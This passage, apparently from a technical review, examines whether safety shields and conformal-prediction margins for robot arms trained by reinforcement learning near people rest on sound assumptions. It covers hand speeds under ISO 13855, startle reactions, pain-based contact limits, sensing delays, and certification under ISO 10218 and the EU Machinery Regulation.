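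One remedy is to give more weight to recorded movements that have become more common. This requires estimating how much more common they are, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as difficult in high-dimensional spaces and a main obstacle to using these methods. Another remedy is to adjust the margin continuously as new errors come in. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that the resulting guarantee holds only in the long run, after a lengthy warm-up with real people. Its method simulates how people would respond to each new plan of a mobile robot and recalculates the margins from the simulation, so the guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

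The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the problem as less serious. It argues that people usually react little to a robot that keeps a generous distance, as with pedestrians near a cautious self-driving car. This may well be true on a street, but it is less convincing at a shared table, where the reason for predicting human motion is to let the arm come closer.

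An engineer could avoid most of the problem by keeping the worst-case shield during training. Once the policy is fixed, the engineer would record people working beside the arm, calibrate the margins on those recordings, and only then let the arm use the smaller regions. For a miss rate of 0.01%, this takes at least 9,999 independent movements, or about 28 hours of recording at 10 seconds each. A later update to the policy would require new recordings.

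No study seems to have tried this with a robot arm that is trained by deep reinforcement learning and works near people. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) reports that researchers now routinely combine conformal bounds with barrier functions and similar guarantees, but this refers to controllers in general. The closest case is a mobile robot that drives through crowds. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, the robot's policy takes the calibrated uncertainty of each pedestrian's predicted path as an input and learns by constrained reinforcement learning. The robot reached its goal in 96.93% of episodes when the pedestrians behaved as in training, with roughly a quarter as many collisions as the best earlier method. It also coped better than earlier methods when the pedestrians changed their speed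 or behaviour or moved in groups, but these results are measured rates and do not guarantee safety.

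## Whether the assumptions of the proofs hold in a workplace

A margin calibrated on recordings can fail if people start to move differently. The worst-case shields avoid this by assuming nothing about human movement except a top speed, which is 2 metres per second in the 2022 shield and 1.6 in SARA shield. Their proofs also assume that the sensors detect everyone and that the arm and its computer behave as modelled, and SARA shield relies on injury limits as well. Measurements, industrial standards and engineering practice have to support these assumptions, because no proof can establish them.

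### Where the two speeds come from

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* and Thumm and Althoff cite the same source for their different speeds, the second edition of ISO 13855 (International Organization for Standardization, 2010). Engineers use this standard to decide how far from a machine to put a light curtain, so that the machine has stopped before someone who breaks the beam can reach it.

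Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula for this distance:

$$S=K\,T+D_{DS}+Z$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed, and $T$ is the time from the sensor's response to standstill. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and $Z$ allows for things like measurement error and weakening brakes. For hands and arms, $K$ is 2 metres per second. If the resulting distance is more than half a metre, the engineer may recalculate it with the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, but the distance must still be at least half a metre. This is presumably because a person can quickly reach forward by an arm's length but has to walk to get any farther.

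SARA shield uses a speed of 1.6 metres per second for every body part, including the hands. But the arm is meant to work well within half a metre of the hands, where the standard requires 2 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the shield allows for 32 centimetres of hand movement instead of the 40 centimetres that the standard's speed gives. The 2022 shield uses the standard's speed for hands. Neither shield covers someone who reaches at full speed while stepping forward, because the two speeds could then add up to 3.6 metres per second.

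ISO describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) traces the standard back to a European one from 1998, so that experience is long. But most of it is with safeguards at a fixed distance, where an accident requires someone to reach in at full speed while the machine is at its most dangerous. It is better evidence for the distances as a whole than for 2 metres per second as the maximum speed of a hand already beside the arm.

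The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), still leaves out running, jumping and falling, and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. It applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. It also has new rules for hazards that move. According to Pilz, the engineer adds the distance that the machine itself covers:

$$S_M=v_0T-\tfrac12 d\,t_m^2+\tfrac12 a\,t_c^2$$

Here $v_0$ is the machine's initial speed, $d$ its deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, and $a$ the acceleration it might still have during the controller's response time $t_c$. For the earlier example of a point 0.7 metres from a joint that turns at 2 rad/s, $v_0$ is 1.4 metres per second and $d$ is 7 m/s². If we ignore the controller's response time, the point travels 0.14 metres during the 0.2 seconds of braking. Adding 0.4 metres for the hand gives 0.54 metres before supplements. The 2022 shield's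 limits gave 0.61 metres because they also allow for the gradual onset of braking. The shield's distance calculation therefore agrees well with current practice, though its top speed is open to question.

### Quick reaches and startled people

A hand that starts and ends at rest has to move faster than its average speed in between. In the minimum-jerk model, a common mathematical description of reaching, the peak speed is 1.875 times the average, so a 60-centimetre reach in half a second peaks at 2.25 metres per second. During its fastest 0.2 seconds the hand covers 40.4 centimetres, which is almost exactly what the 2022 shield allows for and 8 centimetres more than SARA shield does. This calculation relies on a model, but it suggests that 2 metres per second is typical of a brisk reach and that an arm can move faster.

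Recordings of human movement give mixed evidence on whether the assumptions hold. When Schepp and colleagues tested SaRA, a person punched towards the robot and the tracked markers stayed inside the computed sets. But the study that calibrated predictions on everyday activities had to remove test movements faster than 2 metres per second, so people do sometimes move that fast in everyday activities.

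Startled movements are harder to judge. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people solved a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. At some point the arm approached and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet's edge. Two people then checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as blinks, twitches and evasive movements.

Kirschner and colleagues used these data to build a controller that slows the arm as it gets closer. They aimed to keep reactions to at most 15% of approaches, and tested the controller on eleven people.

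| Arm stopped at | Speed | Reactions, first coder | Reactions, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.41 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.26 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.11 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

In the last row, the arm came within about 4 centimetres of the fingertips, and people still reacted often at 3 centimetres per second. The true rates may be higher for strangers, such as factory visitors, who experience only the arm's first approach. In the first experiment, that approach caused significantly more reactions than later ones, but Kirschner and colleagues left it out when they calculated the probabilities for their controller.

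The study counted reactions but didn't measure how fast people moved, so it can't show whether a startled hand exceeds 2 metres per second. It is more relevant to SARA shield's other premise, that nobody actively moves into a painful contact. People who flinch don't choose their direction carefully, so a hand that jerks away from the gripper may hit the arm's elbow. SARA shield also does nothing to prevent startle. For a blunt tool and a free hand, its energy limit allowed the arm from the earlier examples to move at 0.48 metres per second until contact, while the startle controller slows the robot to 0.18 metres per second at a distance of 10 centimetres.

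Most methods that limit contact force assume that the speed of the person's hand can be ignored. Without this assumption, the arm would have to move much more slowly near people.

### Detecting everyone

The proofs allow for errors in the measured position of the body if the errors have a known maximum. SARA shield also allows for a bounded delay. The 2022 simulation left out sensing, and the real trials of SaRA and SARA shield used motion tracking. Cameras that follow markers, as in the SaRA trials, are precise, but they can't track a visitor who isn't wearing markers.

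Failing to detect a person is worse than measuring their position inaccurately. The shield checks the arm against a list of body parts in the scene, and an error margin can't protect someone who isn't on the list.

Hidden body parts are a more frequent problem. If a hand disappears behind a box, the shield can keep its guarantee by expanding the hand's reachable region from where the cameras last saw it. For a hand speed of 2 metres per second, the region has a radius of 1 metre after half a second, and the arm will usually have to stop. In a handover, the gripper tends to hide the hand just before contact. A neural network can often estimate the hidden hand's position well, but the proof requires a maximum error, which the network doesn't provide.

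Delays also increase the distance a robot must keep from people. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can be 33 milliseconds behind, and the motion predictor in the vision study took another 66. Together, these delays add as much as 20 centimetres to the distance a hand may have moved. Industrial practice allows this kind of uncertainty if the separation distance increases to match. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains that the separation distance in ISO/TS 15066 includes separate terms for uncertainty about the person's position and the robot's.

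Safety-rated sensors do a simpler job than body tracking. ISO lists light curtains, laser scanners that monitor two- or three-dimensional zones, pressure-sensitive mats, and two kinds of camera system, and cites the technical standards for each. The electronic ones have to detect a specified test piece in a specified zone. Their output shows that something is there, but not whether it is a wrist or a face.

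This could be enough for the 2022 shield. Thumm and Althoff say that it also works with light curtains, though the robot would have to move more cautiously. SARA shield would lose more speed, because without data on which body part is near, it would have to apply the face's limit of 0.11 joules everywhere, even for a blunt tool. That would limit the arm in the earlier table to 0.23 metres per second, which is slower than the fixed limit of 0.25 with which the simulated arm covered only 38.5% of its path. SARA shield's 92.6% therefore depends on a kind of sensing that isn't on ISO's list.

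### The people behind the pain limits

Zanella and colleagues trace the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 mainly to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The study involved no impacts, so the limits for collisions are based on the doubling that the standard allows for short contacts. According to ISO/TS 15066, the data are limited and the values may change.

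A hundred people is a decent sample for a pain study but a small one for setting a safety limit. Even if none of them had felt pain below a given value, up to 3% of similar people might, according to the sampling bound in the previous section. That bound may not apply to older or ill people, which matters for tasks like the feeding trials with PACS, where the person being fed is likely to be neither a healthy volunteer nor a factory worker.

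The force limits also depend on the contact area. Zanella and colleagues say that the published values are based on an area of no more than one square centimetre. If the real area is twice as large and the pressure is evenly spread, the permitted force and speed both double. A corner or a thin edge reduces the contact area, which lowers both limits.

ISO/TS 15066 instructs engineers to avoid sharp contact. SARA shield's limits for sharp tools are based on experiments with tissue substitutes, which suggest that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when an edge clamps a hand. When the hand could move away, serious skin injuries occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that caused them in a clamped hand. SARA shield's energy limits for a free hand are more cautious, corresponding to about 3 to 6 times the speed allowed for a clamped hand, depending on the shape of the tool.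 This leaves some room for error in the ratio between free and clamped speeds, but not necessarily in the clamped limits themselves.

### One specification, several permitted speeds

Even engineers who accept the limits can disagree about how to apply them. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) examined a common case in which a robot hits a hand that is lying on a table, detects the collision and backs off within half a second. ISO/TS 15066 calls a contact "transient" if the body part can recoil, but it also describes transient contact as short, so engineers can disagree about whether the term covers a short contact with a hand that can't recoil.

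An engineer who classifies a collision by its duration enters the mass of a free hand, 0.6 kilograms, into the collision formula, while one who classifies it by whether the hand is clamped treats the hand as immovable. Both use a force limit of 280 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues calculated the speed each approach permits for four commercial robots, then drove each robot into a measuring device at the lower of its two speeds.

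| Robot | Speed if duration counts | Speed if clamping counts | Force at the lower speed, central / outer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 1.25 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 316 N / 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 1.29 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 289 N / 228 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 1.27 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 368 N / 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 1.25 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 427 N / 292 N |

At the higher speed, the UR10e and the TM5 have about 20 times as much energy. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their device could take. Even at the lower speeds, five of the eight forces were above the limit.

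The TM5 result also raises the question of whether SARA shield's energy limits would keep contact forces within limits on other arms. By the specification's mass formula, the TM5 carried about 0.44 joules, less than the 0.49 that SARA shield allows against a hand, but it still pressed with 427 newtons. The formula may have underestimated the robot's mass in that position. Kirschner and colleagues also say that a good model would need to include how sensitively a robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking. If the motors keep pushing after the first touch, the energy at first touch doesn't determine the force. SARA shield stayed within its force limits in 100 clamping tests on one arm with a force sensor at its tip. An engineer who moves it to a different arm should probably repeat those tests.

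These tests take time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, so three points and two body parts take more than five hours. Engineers have to repeat the measurements whenever the robot's workplace changes. If the robot follows a programmed path, they can list the places where it might trap someone. A learned policy chooses its own movements, so they have no such list, and measurements can only sample what the robot might do. This is a good argument for checking every motion while the robot runs, as SARA shield does, though safety then depends on the check being correct.

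### From the proof to the machine

Unlike the 2022 proof, the SARA shield proof allows the arm to deviate from its planned trajectory by a bounded amount. The experiments used a standard feedback controller, and the paper cites earlier work on how to establish such a bound. The bound has to remain valid as the gearboxes wear and for whatever the gripper is holding.

Zanella and colleagues name changing payloads as one reason an engineer may not know a robot's effective mass. The arm with a reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms has 0.49 joules of kinetic energy at 0.48 metres per second. If it picks up a 2-kilogram part and the program doesn't account for the added mass, its energy at the same speed is 0.72 joules, almost 50% above the limit for a hand. The arm would have to slow to 0.40 metres per second to comply.

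A heavy part can also weaken braking. If a joint turning at 2 rad/s can decelerate at only 8 rad/s², instead of the 10 used in the shield's calculations, it takes 0.27 seconds to stop instead of 0.225. A hand can move 9 centimetres in those extra 0.045 seconds. Engineers normally measure the stopping time, and Pilz says they use the highest of ten measurements. Even if the robot's braking doesn't change afterwards, the next stop has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten, which is why the standard's distance formula needs its supplement for things like weakening brakes.

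A proof that an algorithm is correct doesn't rule out mistakes in the robot's program that implements it. The method can also contain mistakes, such as the apparent sign error in SARA shield's published theorem. The shield's developers tested their program, but they don't report a formal verification of the code, in which a tool proves that the program does what the algorithm requires.

The safety proof holds only if each check finishes on time. SARA shield's checks took 0.41 milliseconds on average on a laptop, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The real arm ran at 166.7 cycles per second, which left 6 milliseconds for each check. These figures don't rule out rare long delays. By a standard inequality, up to 0.27% of checks could take longer than 6 milliseconds, or about one every two seconds. The real share is almost certainly much smaller, but a certifier would still want a proven maximum,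 or a separate timer that brakes the arm whenever a result is late.

### Certifying a robot that learns

The main standard for industrial robots has two parts, ISO 10218-1 for the robot itself and ISO 10218-2 for its use in a particular application. ISO revised both in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, the revised second part no longer lets engineers treat a robot as collaborative in itself. Engineers have to design and validate the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The revision moved the contact limits and methods from ISO/TS 15066 into an annex without changing them, so it hasn't strengthened the evidence behind them.

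The parts of a robot that protect people must also be reliable. ISO 13849-1 sorts their safety functions into performance levels. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that level, a thousand arms that each work 2,000 hours a year could together average up to two such failures a year. The figure covers faults in the safety system, such as a broken sensor or a stuck relay, but not cases where every component works and a person moves faster than the shield assumes.

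In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield "certifiable" because it accounts for delays and measurement errors and uses formal methods, but they don't report a certificate. The claim is plausible for the checking algorithm, but ISO defines the safety-related part of a control system as everything from the safety-related input to the safety-related output. For a shield, that includes the cameras, the computer and the signal that makes the motors brake.

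The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, makes this boundary more important. The adopted text requires manufacturers to involve an independent body in assessing the conformity of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

With a shield, manufacturers can argue that the policy doesn't belong in this category, because the shield is a conventional program whose proof doesn't depend on the policy. On this view, the policy is no more a safety component than a human operator with a joystick would be, and a manufacturer could retrain it without changing the part that protects people.

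The argument works for a shield that relies on a laser scanner or light curtain. It is much weaker if a neural network finds the person in camera images, because the safety function then depends directly on a learned model. It is also weaker for the learned distance function that ATACOM used near people and for the calibrated motion predictor in the vision study. It is unclear whether a network that stopped learning before delivery counts as "self-evolving", and manufacturers will want to know before they choose their sensors.

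Even with conventional sensors, the policy still has to be assessed, because the Regulation also requires self-evolving machinery to stay within its defined task and movement space, whether or not the learned part is a safety component. A shield can enforce the movement space but not the task. It would let the arm pick up a knife that nobody expected it to use, or drop a heavy part on someone's foot after the arm has stopped. An assessor has to consider what the arm might pick up, where it might let go, and whether the shield's limits will still fit after the next update.

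No arm trained by deep reinforcement learning and run under a shield of this kind seems to have a published safety certificate for work near people. The closest industrial case in the literature is the pair of soldering arms in the motor factory, but they learned from demonstrations and ran without a verified shield.
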